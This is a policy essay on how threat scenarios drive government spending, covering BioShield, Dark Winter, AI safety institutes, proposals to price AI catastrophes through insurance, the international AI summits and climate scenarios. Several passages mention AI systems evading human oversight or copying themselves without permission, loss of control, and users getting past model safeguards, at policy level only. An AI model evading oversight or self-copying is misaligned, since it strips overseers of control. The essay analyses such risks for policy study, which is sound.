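After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, drug companies told the US government that they had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. Project BioShield, which President George W. Bush proposed in 2003 and Congress enacted in 2004, made the government a guaranteed customer. The health department can now agree to buy a vaccine or drug up to ten years before it is ready. It can pay up to half the price as the company reaches agreed milestones, and the rest on delivery.

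Before the department can sign such a contract, the Department of Homeland Security must find that the agent poses "a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security". The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* lists 14 entries that had passed this test by 2014, including anthrax, Ebola, plague and nuclear materials. The report also shows what the government committed to buy in the program's first ten years.

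| Threat | Amount | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | $1,454 million | Vaccine and antibody treatments |
| Smallpox | $1,085 million | Vaccine for people who can't safely take the standard one; an antiviral drug |
| Botulinum toxin | $476 million | Antitoxin |
| Radiological and nuclear | $235 million | Drugs that help blood cells recover |
| Nerve agents | $58 million | Injections against seizures |

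Anthrax and smallpox took more than three-quarters of the money, and nine of the 14 entries had no BioShield contract at all. A finding therefore allows a purchase but doesn't guarantee one. (Other budgets can pay for ordinary antibiotics, which work against some of the nine, so the lack of a contract doesn't always mean neglect.)

The findings can't explain the size of the fund, because Congress set aside $5.593 billion in the 2004 homeland security budget before it passed the act that said how to spend it. Congress later took back or moved about 40% of the money, mostly to pay for earlier stages of drug development. Naming a threat didn't guarantee a product either. The first and largest contract, worth $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, ended in 2006 when the company, VaxGen, missed a deadline. The contract produced no vaccine, but the rule of paying mainly for results protected taxpayers,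 and VaxGen kept only about $2 million.

The health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, says BioShield has spent more than $12 billion on 39 products over 20 years. ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years* (2024) notes that doctors have used some of these products in emergencies nobody planned. During the mpox outbreak, for example, they used smallpox vaccine and antivirals. This is a benefit, though a fund designed for natural outbreaks would probably have chosen different products.

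A named threat may also help protect a budget in a bad year. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would cut BioShield, which targets named threats, by 15%, from $850 million to $725 million. It would cut health care readiness by 90%, partly by abolishing grants that prepare hospitals for disasters. Hospitals would be useful in almost any catastrophe but aren't tied to a particular one. But the agency that develops drugs against the same threats as BioShield would also lose more than a quarter of its money, even after allowing for salaries that move to another budget line. And the administration may want to end the hospital grants simply because it thinks states should pay for hospitals.

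ASPR's planners have moved away from single threats. In a July 2026 plan, ASPR (2026) attributed about 65% of the estimated five-year need to emerging diseases and products that work against several threats. Pandemic influenza accounted for the largest share of any single threat. These are estimates of what the country needs, and Congress may fund something else.

### Did Dark Winter buy the smallpox vaccine?

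Dark Winter, held at an air force base near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001, is probably the most famous exercise that people credit with changing a budget. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. They learned of a smallpox outbreak in Oklahoma City, had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country, and ran out. By the end of the game the disease had reached 25 states.

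According to Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine, Tara O'Toole, one of the exercise's designers, helped brief Vice President Dick Cheney in September 2001, and "new vaccine was ordered within the week". But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already ordered 40 million doses from the company Acambis in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, in a contract that CIDRAP's *Acambis wins new contract to supply 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine* values at $343 million. The organisers knew about this earlier order, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* mentions in its account of the exercise.

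In September 2001, according to the US health department (HHS 2001), the CDC renegotiated the contract to get 54 million doses by late 2002. This order added 14 million doses and is probably the one Pitt Med had in mind. The much larger order, for 155 million doses at $2.76 each (about $428 million), came on 28 November, after the September attacks and the anthrax letters. After those events, the government would very likely have bought more vaccine even if Dark Winter had never taken place.

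The idea of a smallpox attack mattered much more than the exercise did. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so almost nobody would have bought new vaccine without imagining that someone might release it. In 1999, government biodefence experts had agreed that smallpox was the main biological threat because of the damage it could do, not because an attack was likely. Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a history of this period, describes how those experts struggled to convey their urgency to officials. The Dark Winter exercise gave them a video and well-known witnesses, and they briefed Cheney, the homeland security chief Tom Ridge and leaders of Congress. In Kingdon's terms, the attacks of September 2001 opened a policy window, and the organisers already had their problem and their remedy ready.

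The designers also made sure that no decision available to the players could avert the disaster. Lakoff reports that they examined 34 European smallpox outbreaks and based the rate of spread on one in Yugoslavia in 1972, because that rate would produce a cascading crisis. According to *Scientific American*'s *Uncertain Threat*, each infected person in the exercise passed the virus to ten others, whereas J. Michael Lane, who had run the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said it had rarely spread to more than two or three. If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 10⁴ = 10,000 new cases in the fourth round of infection at the higher rate, and to 3⁴ = 81 at a rate of three.

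The designers defended their figure of ten by pointing out that some European patients had infected ten or more people, and that smallpox had never broken out in a population as mobile and as poorly vaccinated as America's in 2001. This makes ten a reasonable worst case, provided that the people who see the video know it is one. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), an article in a medical anthropology journal, criticises the exercise for borrowing from the Yugoslav epidemic, the source of the figure, while ignoring the social conditions in which it had spread.

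Assumptions like these affect how much preparation costs. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, a 2001 study, supported a stockpile of about 40 million doses. If each patient infected five others and large-scale measures began on day 45, the average need was still only 43 million, but a planner who wanted to be 95% sure of having enough would need 140 million. According to the study, a stockpile of that size could use up money for quarantine and public education, and giving out the doses would take 23 million hours of work.

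The government later planned for 286 million doses, twice the study's cautious figure. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said he wanted a dose for every American. The CDC planned to vaccinate the contacts of each patient, which needs far less vaccine. So the scenario explains why the government bought smallpox vaccine, but the size of the population and a political promise determined how much it bought.

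### Fifteen scenarios and a grants programme

The US government also used scenarios to decide what police, fire and ambulance services should be able to do. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios: 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most common natural disaster, because it thought responders already knew how to handle them.

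GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), an audit by Congress's watchdog, describes how officials then listed every task that the 15 events would require, merged duplicates to get about 1,600, and marked about 300 as critical. They used these to derive 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue or giving medicine to a whole city. The Department of Homeland Security did not rank the scenarios by risk, arguing that it didn't need to because it only wanted to find the full range of capabilities.

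This argument holds up fairly well for the list of capabilities. GAO found that 30 of the 36 were useful for both terrorist attacks and other disasters, so the list was mostly general even though four-fifths of the scenarios were about terrorism. The argument holds up less well for the money. The department had awarded $11.3 billion in grants over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism, and local officials complained that they needed equipment for the emergencies they actually had. They tried to buy equipment that would work for both.

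The September 2001 attacks led to both the grants' emphasis on terrorism and the 12 terrorist scenarios. The scenarios can't explain most of the grants, which came before March 2005, when the department issued its first version of the goals based on the scenarios. A 2002 law and a 2003 presidential directive had already told the department to give terrorism special emphasis. Including a disaster among the scenarios also didn't ensure that the country was ready for it. A major hurricane was one of the 15, but the country was unprepared when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans seven weeks after GAO finished its audit.

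Auditors have struggled to determine what the grants achieved. By March 2008 the grants totaled more than $19 billion, and Jenkins (2008), in *Homeland Security*, told Congress that measuring their effect on national capabilities remained a challenge. Ten years later, GAO's *National Preparedness* found that the work of identifying capability gaps was still unfinished, and said it was too early to tell how that work would affect the grants.

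There is better evidence that naming a threat changes how recipients divide a grant. The department introduced National Priority Areas in fiscal year 2020. A year later it added domestic violent extremism and required recipients to spend a minimum share on it. A later GAO audit found that recipients met the minimum and started related projects. As with BioShield, officials named a threat and money moved within an existing budget. A planner who wants a danger taken seriously may therefore achieve more with a spending rule than with a more compelling scenario.

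### Money for AI safety

AI was not yet part of this system in 2024. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks. They wrote three scenarios to show what was missing: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model, and a user getting past a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They recommended response plans, regular drills and a dedicated emergency unit, but a government could adopt all of these without any rule like BioShield's.

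In Britain the money came before the scenarios. The government announced an initial £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, saying it would help the country build and adopt safe AI. The five scenarios for 2030 appeared that October, and in November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The scenarios can't have caused the original decision, though the discussion around them may have influenced how the institute spent the money. The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, is a simpler case. It funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, so the danger of losing that control determines what the research is about.

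In March 2024, the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. BioShield received $825 million the following year. Both work on the threat of biological weapons, but Congress has funded them very differently. The comparison is a little unfair, since testing a model is much cheaper than making a vaccine.

For each sum, the table shows whether the scenario came before the decision and whether the money would probably have been spent anyway. The answers in the last column are judgements.

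| Money | Date | Scenario | Scenario first? | Spent anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine, $343 million | September 2000 | Smallpox attack | Yes, but Dark Winter came later | Probably not |
| Smallpox vaccine, about $428 million | November 2001 | Smallpox attack | Yes | Yes without Dark Winter; no without the fear of an attack |
| Project BioShield, $5.6 billion | Budget for 2004 | Biological terrorism | Yes, but not the rule on material threats | Some of it, on other products |
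| Emergency services grants, $11.3 billion | 2001 to 2005 | Terrorist attack | Mostly before the 15 scenarios | Yes |
| UK AI taskforce, £100 million | April 2023 | The five AI scenarios | No | Yes |
| US AI institute, up to $10 million | March 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks and AI evading control, from the 2023 executive order | Yes | Unclear |
| UK Alignment Project, £15 million | July 2025 | Loss of control | Yes | Partly, since some funders already paid for such research |

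The main gap in the evidence on AI funding is what the money would otherwise have paid for. An outsider who sees only the winning projects can't tell whether a fund for research on loss of control took money from research on fraud or discrimination, or attracted new money. Funders could make this much clearer by publishing the subjects and sizes of the bids they turned down.

Among AI companies, the closest equivalent to a material threat finding is a capability threshold, such as the one that led to OpenAI's costly extra monitoring of Astra. The company sets the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it and pays for the resulting measures, whereas under BioShield one department makes the finding and another does the buying.

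### Pricing AI catastrophes as insurers price terrorism

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues propose that the US government ask insurers each year what a specific AI catastrophe would cost (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). They take the idea from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 so that the government and insurers would share the losses from a very large attack.

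Each year, the Treasury's insurance office writes a detailed attack scenario and sends it to insurers. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The office gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and asks them to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer calculates its losses, how much of them it would pay, and how much the government would pay. The Treasury receives the results in combined, anonymous form. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the total passed $240 billion.

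The exercise is cheap, at $4 million to $7 million a year for the whole programme, and compulsory for all but the smallest insurers. More than 700 companies seem to have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 in a similar but voluntary exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market in 2023. A government could also learn a good deal from writing the scenario, because that requires deciding what breaks, for how long, and what would have limited the damage.

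The theory behind the proposal is in Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, research that had support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. They borrow a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the average yearly loss is the expected number of catastrophes a year times the average loss from each. One team would write the scenarios, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate both numbers. Separating the teams is sensible because a detailed story easily convinces people, including its writer.

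In the terrorism programme, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, the Treasury asks insurers only for the size of the loss. To take two invented frequencies, if the nuclear scenario happens once in 1,000 years, the average loss is $240 million a year, and if it happens once in 100,000 years, the average is $2.4 million. Even a perfect answer to the Treasury would not distinguish between these two cases. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but that would depend on probability estimates, and the terrorism programme offers no model for making them. Without such estimates, an official might see only a list of very large losses.

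Insurers' estimates are also most believable when their own money is at stake, and for AI it often isn't. Econofact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and says that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers learned to charge for the risk without making their customers much safer. It recommends a national database of AI incidents as the cheapest first step. A database would help insurers estimate common, smaller losses, but it can't show how often to expect a catastrophe that has never happened.

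AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest unless a disaster occurs, in which case they lose money. Each AI developer would pay a higher rate if its safety practices scored worse on an independent index. This would reward caution more directly than an annual survey, but somebody would first have to build an index that investors trusted, and the payout would be of little use after a catastrophe that destroyed the financial system.

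The choice of which losses to count would affect which AI dangers looked expensive. One of the terrorism scenarios, a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, covered damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, so its figures would probably have left out a retired person who died at home. An engineered pandemic might therefore look cheaper than a long cloud failure that killed far fewer people. Gradual disempowerment would produce no insurance claims. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes could be global and could trigger one another, which the simplest version of the formula doesn't allow for. They argue that much of the damage would still resemble losses insurers already estimate, whatever the cause.

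That reply is convincing for cyberattacks, which would be the natural place to start. The Treasury could reuse its 2026 cloud scenario with AI agents in place of the terrorists, and the estimated loss would hardly change. To learn something about AI, it would also have to ask, for example, how many cloud providers the agents could attack at once and whether a week is still a realistic time for restoring service.

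## What the AI summits chose to discuss and what followed

Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host chose the subjects, and each meeting ended with a declaration and a set of promises, none of them binding. The summits allow a rough test of whether scenarios drive policy. If they do, governments that name engineered pandemics as a danger should promise to address them, and the promises should change when the named dangers change.

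### The three headline scenarios in the declarations

The table compares the wording of five official texts: the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), two Seoul documents from the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

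| Text | Signatories | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Special concern about "biotechnology" | Special concern about "cybersecurity" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not named | Not named | Not named |
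| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons | Not named | Models that could "evade human oversight", for example by copying themselves without permission |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58, including China but not the US or UK | Not named | Not named | Not named |
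| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91, including the US, China and UK | Not named | Only "potential security aspects" | Not named |

At Bletchley, governments covered biological danger, cyberattacks and loss of control, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later in Seoul, ministers described biological danger and loss of control much more precisely but left out cyberattacks. The Paris statement left out all three and instead dealt with the reliability of public information, market concentration and AI's energy use.

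The ministers in Seoul left out cyberattacks, which looks odd now because hacking later became the first ability for which OpenAI declared a model Critical. One likely reason is that they could base their sentence about biological and chemical weapons on existing law, citing the two treaties that ban such weapons and a Security Council resolution. No comparable treaty bans cyberweapons, and several of the governments present ran their own hacking operations.

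### How Britain set the scope

The first summit was a project of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who wanted to make the country a global leader in AI safety. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harm of any kind, whether to one person or the whole world. But officials focused the summit on two categories, misuse and loss of control. They wrote that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation.

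The other forums that officials had in mind for discrimination included the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and a G7 process, in which rich countries have most of the influence. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries that came to Bletchley but belonged to none of the three, including Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia. This division of labour suited them less well than other countries, because it left discrimination mostly to forums they had not joined.

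The UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, sorts the risks into three groups: misuse, loss of control, and societal harms such as job losses and bias. The decision to concentrate the summit on two of these groups therefore didn't follow from the paper. Officials had already published the summit's objectives, which focused on frontier AI, on 4 September, about seven weeks before the paper came out.

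The paper is fairly cautious. It acknowledges that some experts think the risks are overstated, and its reviewers included both Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic, and Yoshua Bengio, who takes extinction seriously. It also calls a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk", because people would then never get the technology's benefits. A government that hoped to attract AI companies had an obvious reason to agree.

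The guest list reinforced the summit's scope. Officials planned for about 100 participants, chosen from people "who have already done thinking in this area". This favoured companies and researchers who already worked on frontier AI and were likely to accept the host's choice of subject. About 150 people attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

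CSIS expected the countries at Bletchley to agree easily on biosecurity because, it said, all of them had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Israel had not, but the reasoning still holds because no government there was openly defending biological weapons.

Cyberattacks were harder to discuss. CSIS points out that much of the worry in Washington about AI and hacking concerned China, including the theft of AI companies' secrets. Britain had invited China despite some opposition, and an argument about Chinese hacking could have spoiled the meeting. In a press release the week before, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, UK Government officials limited the misuse under discussion to misuse "by non-state actors". This left out states, the attackers with the most resources. There is also a technical case for the limit, since criminal or terrorist groups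 may gain more from AI than states, which already have skilled hackers and laboratories. Ministers in Seoul used the same phrase about chemical and biological weapons in a text that China did not join, so diplomacy with China is probably only part of the explanation.

Roundtable participants were less alarmed than the agenda suggests. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the roundtables, records the view that the best models of the time made attacks only "slightly easier" for unskilled people. The group on loss of control thought that current models were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk, but that nobody could rule out such a risk from future models. The group still suggested that pausing some frontier development might be suitable.

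### What the critics objected to

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including the main British and American union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla, sent Sunak an open letter. They called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote dangers when algorithms were already getting people fired and marking them down for loans because of their postcode. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length.

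The letter complains about both the guest list and the agenda, which need different remedies, since a meeting about discrimination could still have consisted entirely of technology executives. The complaint about the guest list is harder to rebut. CSIS reports that most of the civil society groups in London that week met at a separate venue because they had not been invited.

Other critics attacked the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called it a "moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. His objection applied to the definition that AI companies used, which covered only models more capable than the best existing ones, but the British definition also included models that matched them.

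The most senior critic was Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), she accepts that AI-designed bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity, but asks whether it is not also "existential for him" when an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She wants AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

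Six months later the ministers at Seoul, including the American one, called it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". The phrase echoes Harris's, which suggests that her argument reached the drafters, though the phrase is common. Her argument changed little else, since the only severe risks the ministers then described were chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight.

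### What Bletchley delivered

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and Harris announced an American one. In the chair's summary, the British institute's task ranges from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

A smaller group also agreed that governments should test new models before release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China had signed the declaration but is not on this list. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

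Some participants wanted to go further, suggesting that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it and that governments might test models early in training. Neither idea appears in the later declarations.

The third product was a scientific report, which the British government commissioned Bengio to lead with advice from a panel representing the participating countries. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025.

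Governments had chosen the subject, the risks of advanced AI, and the scientists sorted those risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories resemble the three in the British discussion paper, except that loss of control became one of several malfunctions. The 2025 edition also covered bias, job losses, privacy, copyright and the environment, which made it much broader than the Bletchley agenda. The second edition, in February 2026, focused on emerging risks at the frontier of AI and dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Neither edition seems to use an explicit test for including a risk, such as OpenAI's five criteria, so readers can't tell how close other risks came to being included.

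### The promises made in Seoul

The ministers at Seoul promised to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The statement issued at Paris nine months later contained no thresholds.

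Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, made a parallel promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, stating which risks it would consider intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

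The promise to publish is easy to check. More companies joined before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20. In 2025, METR counted 12 that had published a framework. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and Zhipu were not on METR's list.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, so the summit doesn't account for all ten. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, although xAI's was only a draft. That timing is hard to explain without the Seoul commitments.

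It is more doubtful whether companies have kept the stronger pledge, to stop if they cannot make a system safe enough. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to give up its unconditional promises is hard to reconcile with that pledge, as is the clause that lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival has done so. But each company defines which risks are intolerable, so outsiders would struggle to show that any company had broken the pledge.

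### The turn at Paris

France's aims differed from Britain's. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the French aims as wider access to reliable AI, AI that does less damage to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. The programme had five themes: public service AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance. The page also advertises the country's 600 AI start-ups and its supercomputers.

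The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatories to the summit's statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States apparently feared too much regulation. Its vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against this and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

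Commercial rivalry was plain at the Paris summit. Ursula von der Leyen, who in 2023 had repeated a warning about extinction, announced a €200 billion AI initiative there. Stieffatre, in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, quotes her as saying global leadership was "still up for grabs".

The summits' agenda began to shift before the change of government in Washington. In May 2024, when Sunak and President Biden were both still in office, the Seoul summit gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. French contact groups, which eventually involved more than 800 people, began preparing the Paris programme that summer, months before Donald Trump won the election. His victory probably explains why the United States didn't sign the Paris declaration, but not the French agenda, which reflected what France wanted to promote and what India, its co-chair,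 also cared about.

### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its work in 2023 was meant to include bias.

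In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and to focus on "demonstrable risks". The department's examples of these risks included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

| Danger | British institute after February 2025 | American institute after June 2025 |
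|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Not prominent in the announcement, but kept in its work | Not named |
| Bias | Dropped as a focus | Not named |
| New emphasis | Fraud and child abuse images | Foreign AI systems |

Despite its new name, the British institute continued to test for autonomy and even for political persuasion, and five months after the change it launched the Alignment Project on loss of control. In the US, the Super Intelligence Force put loss of control back on the agenda in October 2026 by including it in the report it commissioned.

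Biological weapons and cyberattacks probably survived both changes because each country already had agencies and laws to deal with them. A new minister could drop the word "safety" and still want to know whether a model could help a terrorist. No comparable agencies or laws covered loss of control, and bias had become a partisan subject in the US.

### New Delhi drops almost everything

India wanted the fourth summit to spread the benefits of AI to more countries. The summit's declaration has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. Its passage on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Every initiative it mentions is optional, from a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI to a network of scientific institutions.

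According to GDN Online, 86 countries and two international organisations initially signed the New Delhi Declaration. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that three more countries then brought the total to 91. The United States and Britain signed, a year after refusing to do so in Paris. Britain had objected that the Paris text said too little about national security, but the New Delhi text contains hardly more on the subject. Britain may have seen little point in staying outside an agreement that imposed no obligations.

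Companies also made new promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first concerns evidence about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). This evidence could give governments early warning of job losses, which safety frameworks leave out, but it would not help stop a dangerous release. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

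The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published about two weeks earlier, had narrowed its list of risks towards biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The declaration that governments then signed referred to these risks only through its wording on security. The report may have influenced officials at home, but it did not guide the summit texts.

### Did the promises follow the dangers?

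The promises made at each AI summit matched the dangers discussed there. The Bletchley and Seoul summits discussed catastrophic dangers, and model testing, safety institutes and company frameworks followed. The Paris and New Delhi summits discussed unequal access, jobs and energy, and projects on those subjects followed. But each summit's host drafted both the list of dangers and the list of promises, so the two were likely to match whether or not one caused the other.

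Work on a danger can continue after the summit declarations stop naming it. The declarations dropped cyberattacks in Seoul, but companies and institutes kept testing for them. The institutes and the scientific report also continued after all three headline scenarios had disappeared from the texts. Naming a danger isn't enough to keep work on it going, either. The Seoul ministers described two dangers in detail and set a date for proposing thresholds, but produced no shared thresholds in Paris.

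A specific person or organization was responsible for each promise that lasted. The British institute had staff and a budget, Bengio was commissioned to write a report, and companies had to publish a document under their own names by a known date. By contrast, 27 governments and the EU shared responsibility for the Seoul thresholds, and none of them would be individually blamed if nothing happened.

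It is also unclear how much of this would have happened without a summit. In April 2023, before Bletchley, Britain had already funded the taskforce that later became its institute, and Biden's executive order on AI came out two days before the meeting began. The summit probably brought the American announcement forward. The report is the outcome most likely to have depended on the summit, since the participating governments agreed to it there and the host commissioned it as a result.

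Commercial rivalry explains why governments retreated from shared rules better than it explains which dangers they kept working on. Governments that wanted their own companies to win had reason to avoid binding limits, but they kept paying for tests of AI models' biological and hacking abilities. Those tests serve national security, and governments can also use them to learn what their rivals' models can do.

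Later meetings have so far not returned to the headline scenarios. In July 2026 several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking there for about 40 countries, warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). These resemble the harms that the excluded groups wanted Sunak to discuss in 2023.

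Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and wants it to deal with the participation of developing countries. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government set the direction in August 2026 and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying it out. This was before Coxon's warning in September and before Australia learned of the Medicare breach, so if loss of control appears in the Geneva declaration, those events will be a more likely cause than the host's original plan. Its absence would suggest that the host's interests matter more than even a year of real incidents.

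## What climate planning shows about revising and retiring scenarios

A scenario that was reasonable when written can be misleading ten years later. Climate scientists have replaced their scenarios several times since 2000, but old ones can still cause a lot of trouble. Critics were attacking RCP8.5, the most famous worst case, by 2017, yet the scientists responsible for the next set of scenarios did not call its emissions "implausible" until April 2026.

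### How a worst case became business as usual

To run a climate model, a large computer simulation, scientists have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Research groups around the world use the same few emissions scenarios so that they can compare results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies heavily on those results.

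Researchers developed RCP8.5 in 2011 as one of four such scenarios. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. According to Eos, a science magazine, they meant it as a "very high baseline emission scenario", with warming of nearly 5°C above preindustrial levels by 2100. Its 2017 successor, SSP5-8.5, kept the same heating and added a story in which people exploit fossil fuels widely and more of the world adopts energy-intensive lifestyles.

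The word "baseline" probably caused much of the confusion. To a modeller it means a world without climate policy, used to measure what a policy would achieve. Other readers took it to mean what would happen if nothing changed. Researchers who wanted to show the results of inaction therefore often chose RCP8.5, and some called it "business as usual", although its developers meant it as a very high baseline rather than a typical one.

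The choice of baseline can greatly change a study's conclusions. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, a Carbon Brief explainer, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. SSP5-8.5 gave 4.7°C of warming in 2100, and an older scenario with strong climate policy gave 1.8°C. The policy would therefore avoid 2.9°C of warming if the baseline were SSP5-8.5, but only 1.1°C if the baseline were the policies in force in 2025, which lead to 2.9°C of warming.

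In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, assumed a return to coal on a scale that the evidence about usable coal did not support. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, writing in *Nature* in 2020, asked colleagues to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. If the coal assumptions are wrong, somebody has to write a new scenario, but a misleading label can be corrected quickly by describing the existing scenario accurately.

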